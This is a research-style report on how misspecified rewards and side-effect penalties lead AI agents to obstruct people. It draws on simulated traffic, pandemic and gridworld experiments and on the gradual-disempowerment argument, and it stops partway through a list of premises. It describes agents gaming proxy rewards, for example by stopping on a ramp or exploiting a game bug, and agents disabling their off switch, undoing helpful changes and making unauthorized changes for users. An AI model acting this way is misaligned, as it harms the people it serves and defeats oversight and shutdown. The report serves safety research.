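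*Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency* (2025) proposes measuring discomfort by occupants' feedback and how often they adjust the system. This captures preferences that a standard comfort range misses, but it would also count people as comfortable if they gave up on the thermostat and put on a coat.

It is hard to tell how often real controllers save energy this way. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, reviewed 104 papers on field tests and judged that 71 percent used methods that could make the reported savings unreliable.

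### When people are the expense

An institution that minimizes its total costs has a reason to reduce both the cost of looking after people, such as heating, and the cost of employing them, such as wages. A clinic can always spend less by treating fewer patients with fewer nurses, and it can reduce its spending to zero by closing.

Most institutions can't reduce human activity very far to meet these targets, because they need people. A clinic without nurses has no income, and a government that impoverishes its taxpayers soon runs short of money. This need protects people only until machines can replace them, as with the factory workers discussed earlier.

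Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply that reasoning to whole societies. They argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI system rebelling or any sudden jump in capabilities. The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way through deliberate choices, such as voting and buying, and also because these systems depend on human labor and thought.
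3. As AI replaces that labor and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence in one spreads to the others.
6. If all of them drift together, people end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and may eventually be unable to survive.

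The argument depends mainly on its second step. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers receive about 60 percent of US output and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending, so the economy consists mainly of people producing things for other people. States depend on citizens to pay taxes, run the administration and serve as soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states as evidence of what happens when this dependence weakens. These states live largely on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less accountable to their citizens.

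That evidence is suggestive but mixed. Norway has vast oil revenues and remains a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found oil. Rich countries also spend heavily on retired people. Defenders of the argument can reply that workers pay for those pensions and expect to need them one day. Nobody has yet seen a state that needs almost none of its citizens' labor, so the comparison is limited.

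The third step relies on competition. An AI system can work without rest, and a company can copy it for the cost of computing power. People could lose influence even if no manager wants that, because a firm that keeps slower and more expensive people in charge, including those who check the AI's work, may lose business to one that doesn't.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 1,000 while people's income rises from 60 to 90. People are 50 percent richer, but their share of the economy has fallen from 60 percent to 9 percent. This is relative disempowerment, and life may still be comfortable. If AI-run businesses then bid up land and energy to three times their original price, people can afford only half as much of either as they could before the economy grew. Absolute disempowerment begins when they can no longer afford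 what they need to live.

### Owners, voters and customers

People who lose their wages could still own shares in the companies that replace them. Kulveit and colleagues cite a reply by Beren Millidge, who argues that owning capital doesn't preserve power during rapid growth. His example is the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and lost its power to entrepreneurs. This supports relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment, since the aristocrats lost power to other people and many stayed rich for generations. Share ownership also does little for the many people who own almost nothing, unless governments redistribute the shares.

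Voters could demand that the government tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues answer that this moves the problem from the economy to the state. The government would rely less on citizens' taxes, and so on their cooperation, while they would rely on its goodwill for their income. AI could also help the state predict and suppress protests, and replace soldiers who might have refused to fire on protesters. The disagreement is about whether elections can still constrain a government that could safely ignore the result. Countries with independent courts and a long history of handing over power after elections have a better chance, though Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken those protections too.

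One objection is that companies need customers, and customers need wages. This is true of the economy as a whole but not of any single company. Suppose a firm saves $1 million a year by replacing workers who spend 1 percent of their wages on its products. It loses $10,000 in sales, and the rest of the lost spending falls on other firms, which face the same choice. Companies also don't need human customers if governments, investors and other AI-run companies can buy what they make.

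Lost demand could still slow the process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios of this kind, which share the assumption that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. But mass unemployment could lead to unrest, bank failures or a collapse in the investment that pays for new AI systems. Any of these might give people time to respond, or do enough damage to leave them worse off.

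### Early evidence from the labor market

If the argument is right, workers' share of income will fall as AI takes over their tasks. In January 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that labor received 53.8 percent of output in the nonfarm business sector in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest share since its records began in 1947. This series differs from the one behind the 60 percent figure. The share in this series has been falling since around 2000, long before language models, so AI can't explain most of the decline.

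Employment figures are a more direct test. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2025), used payroll records to compare occupations with different exposure to AI. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 percent relative to others, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. In March 2026 Massenkoff and McCrory, two economists at Anthropic, reported no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers, but they found tentative signs that employers had slowed their hiring of young people in those jobs. Anthropic sells the technology being studied, but the two studies agree fairly well.

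By early 2026, AI appeared to be keeping some young people out of certain jobs without pushing many workers out of theirs. AI has improved a great deal since then, and unemployment figures can lag behind what employers can already automate. The figures also can't show whether governments and companies will serve people less once they stop needing their work, which is the argument's central claim.

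## Simulated agents that learned to hold people back

In a simulator, researchers can isolate the effect of a single objective by changing one term of a reward, training an agent on it, and comparing the results. Labor statistics can't isolate that effect because they mix many causes. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tests nine flawed proxies in simulation, and one of its agents is the clearest experimental case of a system that scores better by stopping people.

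They used four simulated environments: road traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each, they wrote a true reward to represent what designers want, and one or more deliberately flawed proxies. They trained agents of different sizes on each proxy, then scored them on the true reward. The largest neural networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment.

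| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
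| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies led to a lower true reward. In four of those five, the agent adopted a different kind of behavior beyond a certain model size, and the true reward dropped sharply. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition.

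### The car that stopped on the ramp

In the third traffic case, cars from an on-ramp merge onto a busy highway. Most cars follow a standard model of human driving, in which drivers go as fast as they can but slow down near the car ahead. The agent controls the acceleration of the self-driving cars. It observes the positions and speeds of these cars and of the cars directly ahead of and behind them. Designers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards a high average speed across all cars, which seems reasonable because people usually arrive sooner when traffic moves faster.

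The smaller models merged, which slightly slowed the cars already on the highway. The larger models stopped on the ramp and never merged. Highway traffic no longer had to make room for them, so the average speed rose while the passengers on the ramp stayed stuck. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) later studied the same task in *Correlated Proxies* and noted that the stopped car also blocked the cars behind it.

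A small example shows why the average speed rises. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and 2 are on the ramp, each with 1,500 meters to go. If the ramp cars merge, all 22 travel at 25 meters per second. If the first ramp car stops, both ramp cars stand still and the highway cars speed up to 30, so the average across all 22 rises to about 27.

| | Ramp cars merge | Ramp cars stop |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed (meters per second) | 25 | 27.3 |
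| Highway trip (seconds) | 60 | 50 |
| Ramp trip, after ten minutes (seconds) | 60 | 600 and rising |
| Average trip, after ten minutes (seconds) | 60 | 100 and rising |

The 20 highway cars gain 5 meters per second each, or 100 in total, while the 2 ramp cars lose 25 each, or 50 in total. A car can't go slower than zero, so a stopped car lowers the average speed by the same amount however long its driver waits, while the driver's commute time keeps growing.

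With four cars on the ramp, the gain and the loss would be equal, and with more, merging would score better. But if the ramp holds only two cars and the average covers only the highway and the ramp, drivers further back don't affect it.

The ramp agent scores better because the people on the ramp don't reach the highway, whereas the stalled self-driving car in San Francisco gained nothing by holding people up. Road space corresponds to the shared budget in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

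### Ramp meters that count the queue

Holding cars back on a ramp can be good for drivers overall. Many highways have ramp meters, traffic lights that let cars on gradually, because too many cars merging at once can abruptly reduce the highway's capacity. *Ramp Metering Control via Hybrid State Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mehamlia, Farhi and Bouali, 2026) trained a controller for such a light and tested it in 50 simulated hours of traffic. Total travel time was 35 percent lower than with no meter, but the queue was longer and backed up beyond the ramp for an average of 69 seconds per hour instead of 1.5.

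The reward for this controller also favors high speeds but subtracts points for the queue on the ramp. Perfect traffic flow earns about 3 points per decision, while a full ramp subtracts 21. The controller must also choose a green light of between 5 and 40 seconds in every cycle, so it can't close the ramp. The 5-second minimum is a simple activity floor. The queue penalty alone wouldn't guarantee access, since the controller would lose very few points for a short queue that never moved.

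### Earlier restrictions in a simulated pandemic

In the pandemic task, the agent sets social distancing rules for a simulated population modeled on Austin, Texas. Each day it sees test results, but not the true number of infections, and can raise, lower or keep the current restrictions, which have five levels. The proxy covers public health and the burden of restrictions but omits political cost.

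The larger model imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. But it tightened the rules when there were few visible signs of disease, which Pan and colleagues thought might provoke public unrest.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) gives the formula that determines how serious that fault is. The true reward subtracts a political penalty when the agent raises restrictions by one level while fewer than 0.5 percent of the population are infected, critically ill or dead. If that share is zero, the penalty is 10 points, the same as for 100 days under the strictest rules. At 0.25 percent, it is 2.5 points, the same as for 25 such days.

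This is a weaker example of holding people back, because the proxy did include restrictions and the larger model kept them low on average. Many people would prefer a short early lockdown to a long late one. Political anger can be a real harm, but it isn't a loss of human activity.

The insulin task is less relevant to this report's subject. The larger model reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, which made treatment more expensive. Pan and colleagues treated cost as the true objective, on behalf of a patient who can't afford the safest treatment. Laidlaw and colleagues used the same simulator with health as the true objective and cost as the proxy. Whether an agent has gamed its reward therefore depends on whose wishes the true reward represents.

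### What greater capability changed

Besides varying model size, Pan and colleagues let the traffic agent control acceleration more finely. The proxy reward stayed about the same, but the true reward fell. When they gave the pandemic agent better information through more testing, its true reward fell slightly. In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that underweights smooth movement raised the true reward at first and later lowered it.

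Greater capability didn't always make results worse. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, but the true reward was the game score. Larger models steered better and survived longer, so they scored more points by passing checkpoints. Some agents, however, found a bug that held the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without playing.

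Not every agent showed the ramp failure, either. To study how to detect bad agents, Pan and colleagues classified 23 agents rewarded for average speed and judged 7 problematic. The agent they trusted as the standard for acceptable driving had only four hidden units, the internal nodes of a neural network. A designer who tested only that agent would have seen cars merging normally.

These experiments are good evidence that ordinary training can find such an optimum without anyone intending it, and that tests on a less capable agent can miss it. They are weak evidence of how often this happens in practice, because Pan and colleagues introduced the flaws on purpose and their simulated drivers couldn't complain or take another route. On a real highway, people would notice a permanently blocked ramp within minutes, but a controller that added one minute to every ramp driver's trip might go unnoticed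 for years.

The agents also learned from the simulator and its reward, not from human writing about what passengers want, so their behavior is weak evidence of what a system that had learned from such writing would do.

### Penalizing departures from a reference policy

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a reference policy is one that designers already consider acceptable. Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy reasonable if it correlates positively with the true reward in the situations that the reference policy encounters. They say reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

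Their reference policy for traffic imitated human drivers. For these drivers, higher speeds were correlated with shorter commutes, so average speed qualified as a proxy. Pan and colleagues had found a negative correlation in the same task, but they measured it in the agents they were training. The two findings are compatible because human drivers almost never stop permanently on a ramp.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained agents to maximize

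proxy reward − λ × √χ²

Here χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how differently the agent and the reference policy distribute their time across situations and actions. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty and, in theory, should be smaller when the proxy correlates more closely with the true reward.

Suppose the reference policy spends 1 moment in 1,000 stopped on the ramp. If the agent spends 2 in 1,000 there and otherwise behaves the same, √χ² is about 0.03. If it spends half its time there, √χ² is about 16. The penalty is therefore small for slight departures from the reference policy but very large for a permanent stop.

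They proved that, with λ at its theoretical value, an agent whose gain in proxy reward exceeds the penalty must also beat the reference policy on the true reward. The proof assumes that the agent enters only situations that the reference policy also enters. The table gives median true rewards over five training runs, where numbers closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic |
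|---|---|---|
| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 |
| Trained on the proxy, best chi-squared penalty | −1.15 | −10.68 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 |

In the traffic task, the penalty prevented the failure and closed 84 percent of the gap between the reference policy and an agent trained on the true reward. In the pandemic task, it closed only 16 percent. Staying close to the reference policy avoids the worst policies but can also rule out policies much better than the reference.

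The results depended heavily on the strength of the penalty, λ. At a quarter of the best value, the traffic agent did almost as badly as with no penalty. At half the best value, the median run was fine, but results varied so much that at least one run must have failed badly. Laidlaw and colleagues found the best value by comparing true rewards, which designers usually can't measure.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that some agents trained with the penalty still entered situations that the reference policy never visited. The penalty relies on a second neural network to estimate how unusual each situation is, and that network had received too little training. Training it more reduced the problem.

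Liu and colleagues also proposed an agent that maximizes its score under the least favorable reward that still correlates with the proxy to an assumed degree. This improved worst-case scores across their test environments. One version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features that designers have listed. It lost some of its advantage when the true reward used features missing from the list, such as commute time in the traffic task.

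All these methods penalize departures from the reference policy, so they protect people's activity only to the extent that the policy already allows it. If the policy comes from drivers who merge freely, the penalty discourages blocking the ramp, but if it comes from a traffic authority that closes the ramp every evening, the penalty discourages reopening it. An agent that learned its reference policy from a hospital where patients spend most of the day in bed would be penalized for getting them up.

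### Quantilizers

Designers can also limit optimization by having a system choose at random among fairly good actions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) introduces such a system, the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor developed there. A quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as what human drivers do. It ranks them by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction, for example the best 10 percent.

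With that setting, no action can become more than 10 times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. If human drivers block the ramp once in 10,000 merges, the quantilizer blocks it at most once in 1,000, even if blocking gets the highest score. In that case, a system that maximized the score would block the ramp every time.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where the trusted distribution would come from and how designers would choose an acceptable level of risk. Choosing from a smaller top fraction appears to improve performance, possibly until the system suddenly fails. A quantilizer also has no particular reason to preserve the same limit in other agents it builds or modifies. Like the penalty, it offers little protection if the trusted distribution already keeps people from acting.

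### Describing the goal in words

Designers could describe what they want and have a language model write the reward, instead of writing a formula themselves. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this with Gemini 3 on Pan and colleagues' traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks. Language models wrote the descriptions from the intended reward or a summary of it. Some descriptions resembled what a careful person might write, while others explained the intended reward in much more detail.

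The researchers scored each written reward by comparing how it and the intended reward ranked 500 simulated runs. A score of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship. For a traffic goal that combined speed, safe distances and smooth driving, rewards written directly from the realistic description scored 0.27, and those written from the detailed description scored 0.17.

They also had language models propose measurable features and then learn the weights by comparing imagined outcomes. With realistic descriptions, this raised the score on one insulin goal from 0.27 to 0.85 but didn't help with the combined traffic goal.

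For the other traffic goal, average speed alone, the directly written rewards scored 0.94 from the realistic description and 1.00 from the detailed one. Average speed is the proxy that led Pan and colleagues' larger models to block the ramp, so the perfect score means the language model accurately reproduced an objective already known to fail.

The realistic description warns against stuck cars on the grounds that average speed would fall to near zero, but in the 22-car example, average speed rises when the ramp cars stop. The description also says a self-driving car may "wait a moment on the ramp" to prevent a jam, and recommends slowing one car if that keeps ten others moving fast. A person would probably understand that the car should merge eventually, but a reward that contains only average speed has no term for how long the car waits.

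Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues didn't train agents on the written rewards, so it is unknown whether such agents would have blocked the ramp. A high ranking score wouldn't rule this out, because a reward can order nearly all of 500 runs correctly and still give its highest score to a bad one. Stating in the description that no driver should wait more than two minutes would help only if the written reward measured each driver's wait and penalized long waits heavily enough.

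## Side-effect penalties that make an agent stop people from acting

Designers can penalize changes to the world instead of departures from a reference policy. A robot whose only objective is to carry a box across a room may break a vase on the way, and nobody can list in advance everything it should leave alone. A side-effect penalty penalizes the agent for any change beyond its task, so it can protect things the designers forgot to list. But people also change the world whenever they eat, build or move house. If the penalty covers those changes, the agent can score better by preventing them.

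### The penalized reward

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward at each step as

r − β × d(state, baseline)

Here r is the reward for the task, and the baseline is the state of the world that designers compare the current state with. The deviation measure d is the distance between the two, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If breaking a vase adds a penalty of 5 points and the extra time to walk around it loses the agent 1 point, the agent walks around it. If breaking eggs also adds a penalty of 5 points but an omelette earns 50, the agent still makes the omelette.

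The simplest deviation measure, unreachability, is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. It hits its maximum after any irreversible change, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability, which averages the agent's losses over all possible states s:

d = average of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

R(x; s) is the reachability of s from x. It is 0 if the agent can't get from x to s, and γⁿ if the shortest route takes n steps, where γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γ is 0.99, a state 10 steps away has a reachability of about 0.90.

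*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed attainable utility, which measures side effects using a set of goals instead of states. For each goal, it compares the most reward the agent could earn from the current state with the most it could earn from the baseline, counting gains as well as losses. Both kinds of measure depend on what the agent can achieve, not what people can, so a robot that has the key to a bridge loses nothing by locking it.

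### The sushi restaurant

Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated restaurant to test these penalties. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it if it arrives. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. It can get there by two equally long routes, one of which knocks the dish off the belt.

Suppose the baseline is the starting state, with the dish on the belt. Once the person eats the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that includes it. If 60 of 100 possible states include the dish, relative reachability gives a penalty of about 0.6 (ignoring discounting). If the agent takes the dish away and can still reach 40 of those 60 states, the penalty is 0.2. Both routes earn the same 50 points, so even a tiny β is enough to favor taking the dish.

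The trained agents took the dish under both the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties. An agent with no penalty left the dish alone most of the time, so the penalty caused the interference. Turner and colleagues found the same fault in a similar test, in which an agent with a starting-state baseline blocked a pallet on its way to a person.

The unreachability penalty didn't cause interference in the restaurant, but only because it was too crude. The belt moved at once, which made the starting state unreachable whatever the agent did. The penalty therefore stayed at its maximum and didn't affect the agent's route.

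### Comparing with an agent that does nothing

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent gains nothing by preventing it.

This baseline has a different fault, called offsetting. In another test, a vase on a belt will fall and break unless the agent removes it. Removing it earns 50 points. Because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent keeps losing points for it. So the agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

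Offsetting can also take options away from people. If a town rewards an agent for opening a bridge that would otherwise have stayed closed, the agent can collect the reward and then close the bridge again.

Turner and colleagues used the stepwise inaction baseline to avoid offsetting. This baseline compares the agent's latest action with doing nothing at that step. The agent is penalized only once for removing the vase, at the same step that it gets the reward. At the next step, the comparison starts from a world where the vase is already safe.

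Comparing only the next moment would miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, doing nothing at that step would not have saved it. The method therefore compares two inaction rollouts, which predict what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. One starts after the agent takes the action, and the other starts as if it hadn't.

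Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of baseline and measure. They added a third task, in which the agent must push a box aside without trapping it in a corner.

| Baseline | Measure | Leaves the sushi | Leaves the vase safe | Keeps the box out of the corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Unreachability | Yes | Yes | No |
| Starting state | Relative reachability | No | Yes | Yes |
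| Starting state | Attainable utility | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inaction | Unreachability | Yes | Only without discounting | No |
| Inaction | Relative reachability | Yes | Only without discounting and counting only losses | Yes |
| Inaction | Attainable utility | Yes | Sometimes, if counting only losses | Yes |
| Stepwise inaction | Unreachability | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stepwise inaction | Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
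| Stepwise inaction | Attainable utility | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The stepwise baseline passed all three tests with either of the finer measures. These results are clear but come from tiny grids. The researchers also chose β separately for each test and, like Laidlaw and colleagues, relied on a true score that real designers usually lack.

### Stopping people from switching the agent off

A side-effect penalty that counts only lost options can lead an agent to disable its own off switch. If the agent does nothing, it shuts down and can't achieve anything. Disabling the switch leaves it with more options than doing nothing would, and the penalty doesn't count that gain.

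In Turner and colleagues' test, the agents whose penalties counted only losses disabled the switch. An agent that used attainable utility, the stepwise baseline and inaction rollouts left the switch alone, because staying on was such a large change from shutting down. However, counting gains also penalizes the agent for improvements that people would welcome.

### Rewarding the ability to do later tasks

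These penalties rested mostly on intuition and small tests. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues looked for a firmer basis, arguing that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else. For example, an agent that breaks a vase can't put flowers in it later.

Their method gives the agent an extra reward for still being able to do later tasks. It treats every possible state as an equally likely later goal. A goal that takes n steps to reach contributes γⁿ, and one that the agent can't reach contributes nothing.

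This reward alone also gives the agent a reason to interfere. Once someone eats the sushi, no later task that needs it is possible, so the agent keeps more reward by taking the sushi away first. In the 2020 version of the restaurant, the agent interfered even though it had to take a longer route to do so.

The paper gives a formal definition of the fault. Let π′ be a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. Remove the reward for the current task and let W(π) be the total extra reward, with later rewards discounted, that an agent expects from following policy π from the start. An interference incentive exists if, for some policy π,

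W(π) > W(π′)

In other words, an agent with no task at all would still have a reason to do something other than the default.

The simplest example has two states, which could stand for a whole dish and an eaten one. The first turns into the second by default, and this can't be reversed. Suppose the two states are equally likely as later goals, γ is 0.99 and β is 1. After the first time step, the agent earns a total of 0.495 if it lets the dish be eaten and 0.985 if it keeps the dish whole forever. The incentive to keep the dish whole disappears only if the eaten dish is at least 100 times as likely to be the later goal.

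### The fix and its proof

To remove the incentive, Krakovna and colleagues added an imaginary reference agent that follows the baseline policy during the current task. Both agents then attempt the same later task, and the real agent gets credit only once both have finished. If the real agent needs n steps and the reference agent needs m, the credit is γ raised to the larger of n and m. When the person has eaten the sushi in the reference agent's world, the real agent gets no credit for tasks that need the sushi, even if it saved the dish.

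The proof that this works takes three steps:

1. The larger of n and m is never less than m, so the credit for a task is never more than γᵐ.
2. An agent that follows the baseline policy is always in the same state as the reference agent. It needs exactly m steps and earns exactly γᵐ.
3. Adding up over all tasks and moments, no policy can earn more extra reward than the baseline policy, so there is no interference incentive.

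The second step assumes a deterministic world, in which the same actions always have the same results. Without that assumption, it can go wrong. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a person walks into the room 10 percent of the time and knocks over a vase. If the two agents' worlds vary independently and the real agent does nothing, the vase survives in both with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. If the real agent keeps the person out, its own vase is safe and the probability rises to 0.9. Keeping the person out therefore earns the agent more credit for any later task that needs the vase.

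The agent should instead compare the outcome of its actions with what would have happened without them, given the same chance events. A simulator can replay those events, but Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator. This gap is serious because people rarely do exactly the same thing twice.

In the deterministic restaurant, adding the reference agent reduced the agent's interferences from one per episode to zero under the exact version of the method. Under a version that estimates the extra reward with a neural network and can handle larger problems, they fell from 0.64 per episode to 0.05.

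### Effects that the agent should undo

The 2020 method compares the agent with one that has done nothing since the start, because the stepwise baseline, which assumes inaction only at the latest step, can remove the agent's incentive to prevent delayed harm. Suppose an agent has to open the front door to go to the store, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. With inaction rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door behind it.

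Krakovna (2020), writing online as Vika, describes a more dangerous case in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. A car speeds up towards its destination, with a red light and a pedestrian ahead. Once the car is moving, doing nothing means hitting the pedestrian, so the stepwise penalty gives it no reason to brake.

Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both offset the effects of the agent's earlier actions, but people want only the first. Krakovna and colleagues suggest comparing outcomes with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start, and using the task reward to prevent unwanted offsetting. For example, an agent that earns points for as long as the vase is safe has a reason to leave it off the belt.

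Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, don't think this solves the problem. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore other harm. Many tasks have no clear point of completion, and an agent that keeps earning reward after it finishes has a reason to resist shutdown. They suggest using a map of causes and effects to separate the consequences of completing a task, which the agent should leave in place, from other changes it made along the way. This approach works best for tasks with a single goal state.

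They also object that doing nothing isn't always safe. An agent driving on a highway will probably crash if it stops steering. Designers could write a safe default for that car, such as staying in its lane and slowing down, but they would need a different default for each kind of task.

### Agents that end up doing nothing

A strong enough penalty stops the agent from acting at all. In Turner and colleagues' 2019 tests, reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the episode, after which the agent could achieve nothing else. The penalty for that loss equaled λ, the setting for the penalty's strength, so the net reward for finishing was 1 − λ. At their usual setting of 0.67, the agent gained 0.33 by finishing, but when λ was above 1, it never finished.

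Weakening the penalty doesn't always help. Lindner and colleagues point out that in many real settings, small actions have large and unpredictable consequences. A slight movement can eventually alter the weather, for example. Nearly every action then carries a large penalty. If designers weaken the penalty until the agent acts, it may no longer prevent serious harm, and there may be no good setting in between. The problem is worse for an agent that predicts consequences in more detail, because it counts more changes.

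The measure must also account for which changes are bad. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a process that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of oxygen. A stronger penalty could lead the system to close the plant without making it favor the oxygen-releasing process.

Results are mixed in larger environments. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells grow and die by themselves. It compared agents trained with an attainable-utility penalty, based on a single automatically generated goal, to agents trained without a penalty.

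| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Add cells, few existing patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Add cells, more existing patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Add cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove cells | About 75% | About the same |

In SafeLife, an attainable-utility penalty can reduce side effects without ruining performance, even when the agent doesn't cause much of the change around it. An agent penalized for any difference from the starting state usually earned nothing in the third task and wandered erratically. When the attainable-utility penalty was strong, the agent stopped moving entirely. SafeLife contains no people, so it can't be used to test whether the agent would obstruct them.

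### Language-model agents

Since 2024, researchers have adapted these ideas to agents that run on language models. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) have several weaker models score each action an agent is considering. The penalty is the total amount by which those scores differ from the scores for a cautious baseline action. Their software strengthens the penalty after a violation and relaxes it after safe steps, so they don't have to guess a fixed strength.

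In tests on a text-based adventure game with moral choices, the agent averaged a reward of 54.0 and a violation rate of 21.5 percent with no penalty. With a target violation rate of 15 percent, it earned 55.5 with a violation rate of 12.7 percent. Always taking the baseline action eliminated violations but earned only 35.0.

Overman and Bayati also prove that, under mild conditions, a strong enough penalty makes the agent always choose the baseline action. Their safety guarantee depends on this result and assumes that the baseline action is harmless. In the game, their baseline was whichever action broke the fewest moral rules. That is a sensible choice, but it requires a list of rules, which a general side-effect penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

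Another approach is to check whether the user authorized each change, which requires no baseline. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2 percent of runs, the agent made a change that the user hadn't authorized, such as canceling an entire series of meetings when asked to cancel only one meeting. When the request was ambiguous and the agent should have asked first, it acted anyway 38.8 percent of the time.

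Under this test, an agent gains nothing by stopping other people, because the changes they make never count against it. But only the user can give permission, so if the user asks the agent to cancel everyone's meetings, that counts as authorized whatever the other people want.

An agent that did nothing would make no unauthorized changes, so *Task Success Is Not Enough* also reports how often each model completed the task.

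### When people stop because the agent has taken over

The people in the restaurant and pallet tests never change their habits because of the agent, but real people do. Suppose 100 volunteers drive frail residents to appointments, and their town gives the job to an agent. If 2 percent of the remaining volunteers quit each week because nobody needs them, 35 are left after a year.

Suppose also that the agent earns 10 points a week for driving and that the deviation measure charges 1 point for each missing volunteer. (The measures above might not count volunteers at all, since the agent can drive without them.) If nobody would have left otherwise, the weekly penalties are:

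| Baseline | Penalty in week 1 | Penalty in week 52 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 2 | 65 |
| Inaction | 2 | 65 |
| Stepwise inaction | 2 | 0.7 |

With the stepwise baseline, the agent always does better by driving, because the penalty in any single week is at most 2 points. By the end of the year, the service has lost two-thirds of its volunteers, but the agent receives almost no penalty. It would also receive no penalty for suddenly stopping, although many residents would then miss their appointments. This is a small version of the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

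With an inaction baseline, the penalty counts the whole loss, which gives an agent that keeps driving a reason to reverse it by force. The agent could cancel rides until former volunteers felt obliged to return. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, warn that undoing old changes can cause severe harm because people may have made decisions that depend on them. A former volunteer may have sold the car or taken a job. An agent that foresaw the penalty might refuse to start driving, even if the volunteers were exhausted and wanted to stop.

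The starting-state baseline has these problems too. It also penalizes the agent when volunteers retire, even if they would have retired anyway, so the agent could gain by pressuring them to stay.

None of the three baselines depends on whether the volunteers wanted to quit. The 65 departures may be no loss if the volunteers were glad to go, and are a real loss if they and the residents valued each other's company, but the penalty is the same either way. Krakovna's post states explicitly that a baseline represents what happens by default, not what should happen.

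An agent could also be compared with people doing the job themselves. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy to use as a baseline the expected performance of an agent that always hands the decision to a human. In the first week, the town's agent would have to do better than 100 practiced volunteers. A year later it would have to do better than only 35, so it could pass more easily without having improved.

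## Would a system that understands people choose such an optimum?

Even if an objective is best met by people doing less, a system built to pursue it might never act that way. The argument that it would rests on four premises:

1. The system pursues its stated objective.
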